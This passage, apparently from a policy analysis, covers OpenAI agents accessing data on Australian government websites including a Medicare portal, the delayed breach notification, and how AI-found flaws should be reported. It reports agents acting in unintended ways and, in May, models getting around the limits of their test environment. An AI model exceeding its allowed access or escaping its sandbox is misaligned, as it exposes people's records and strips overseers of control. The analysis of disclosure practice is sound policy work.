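Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected, but he now thought it better to inform them "even with partial information". He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, which shows how much victims depend on developers to tell them about breaches.

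The hearing also showed that the publicly known cases are a small part of the total. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways. Most of those organisations have not been named, so outsiders cannot tell whether 83 days was typical. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

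Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. The company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes the changes as an attempt to restore the confidence of Australian officials.

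The promise of faster notice warrants some caution. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI had already promised to settle who decides on notifying affected parties. Its security team had by then known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks, but the email to Services Australia was not sent until 15 days after the report.

The Australian government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and has been considering whether the breach broke Australian law. It doesn't appear to have published final findings by early December. It is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. According to Báo Mới, the options include a dedicated AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences. A reporting duty would need to specify both the deadline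 and the office that receives the notice, because otherwise a notice could wait in an agency's inbox, as an earlier email did.

### Why flaws are harder to report than incidents

These cases are a better test of notification than of flaw sharing. Once OpenAI had found the Medicare breach, it knew which organisation to write to, whereas the finder of flaw C has no single victim to contact.

The Hugging Face attack did produce one ordinary flaw report. OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in software made by JFrog, one of OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI (2026) says that it reported them to JFrog, and its technical report adds that the two companies worked together to reproduce the problems and check the patches. At least one flaw later received a CVE identifier. Flaw D (the bug in ordinary software that an AI found) should be handled this way, and the process worked without a government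 intermediary because the vendor responded.

The internal team saw something closer to a model-level flaw in May. Models were getting around the limits of their test environment, with no known harm to outsiders yet. OpenAI had no vendor to notify because the models were its own. Other developers might have wanted to check whether their agents behaved the same way, and the Frontier Model Forum's private channel would have suited such a warning. There is no public information on whether OpenAI sent one.

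Developers are also shortening the time they allow for fixing ordinary flaws. Anthropic announced on 16 November that it will normally disclose serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them to vendors, instead of 90, according to Khaleej Times' *Governments warned* (2026). The policy applies to vulnerabilities reported from 1 January 2027, has exceptions, and does not cover breaches by Anthropic's own models. An agency that reads its reports within two days, as Services Australia did, would still have four weeks to fix a flaw, but a volunteer maintainer with a long queue of AI-found bugs could easily miss the deadline.
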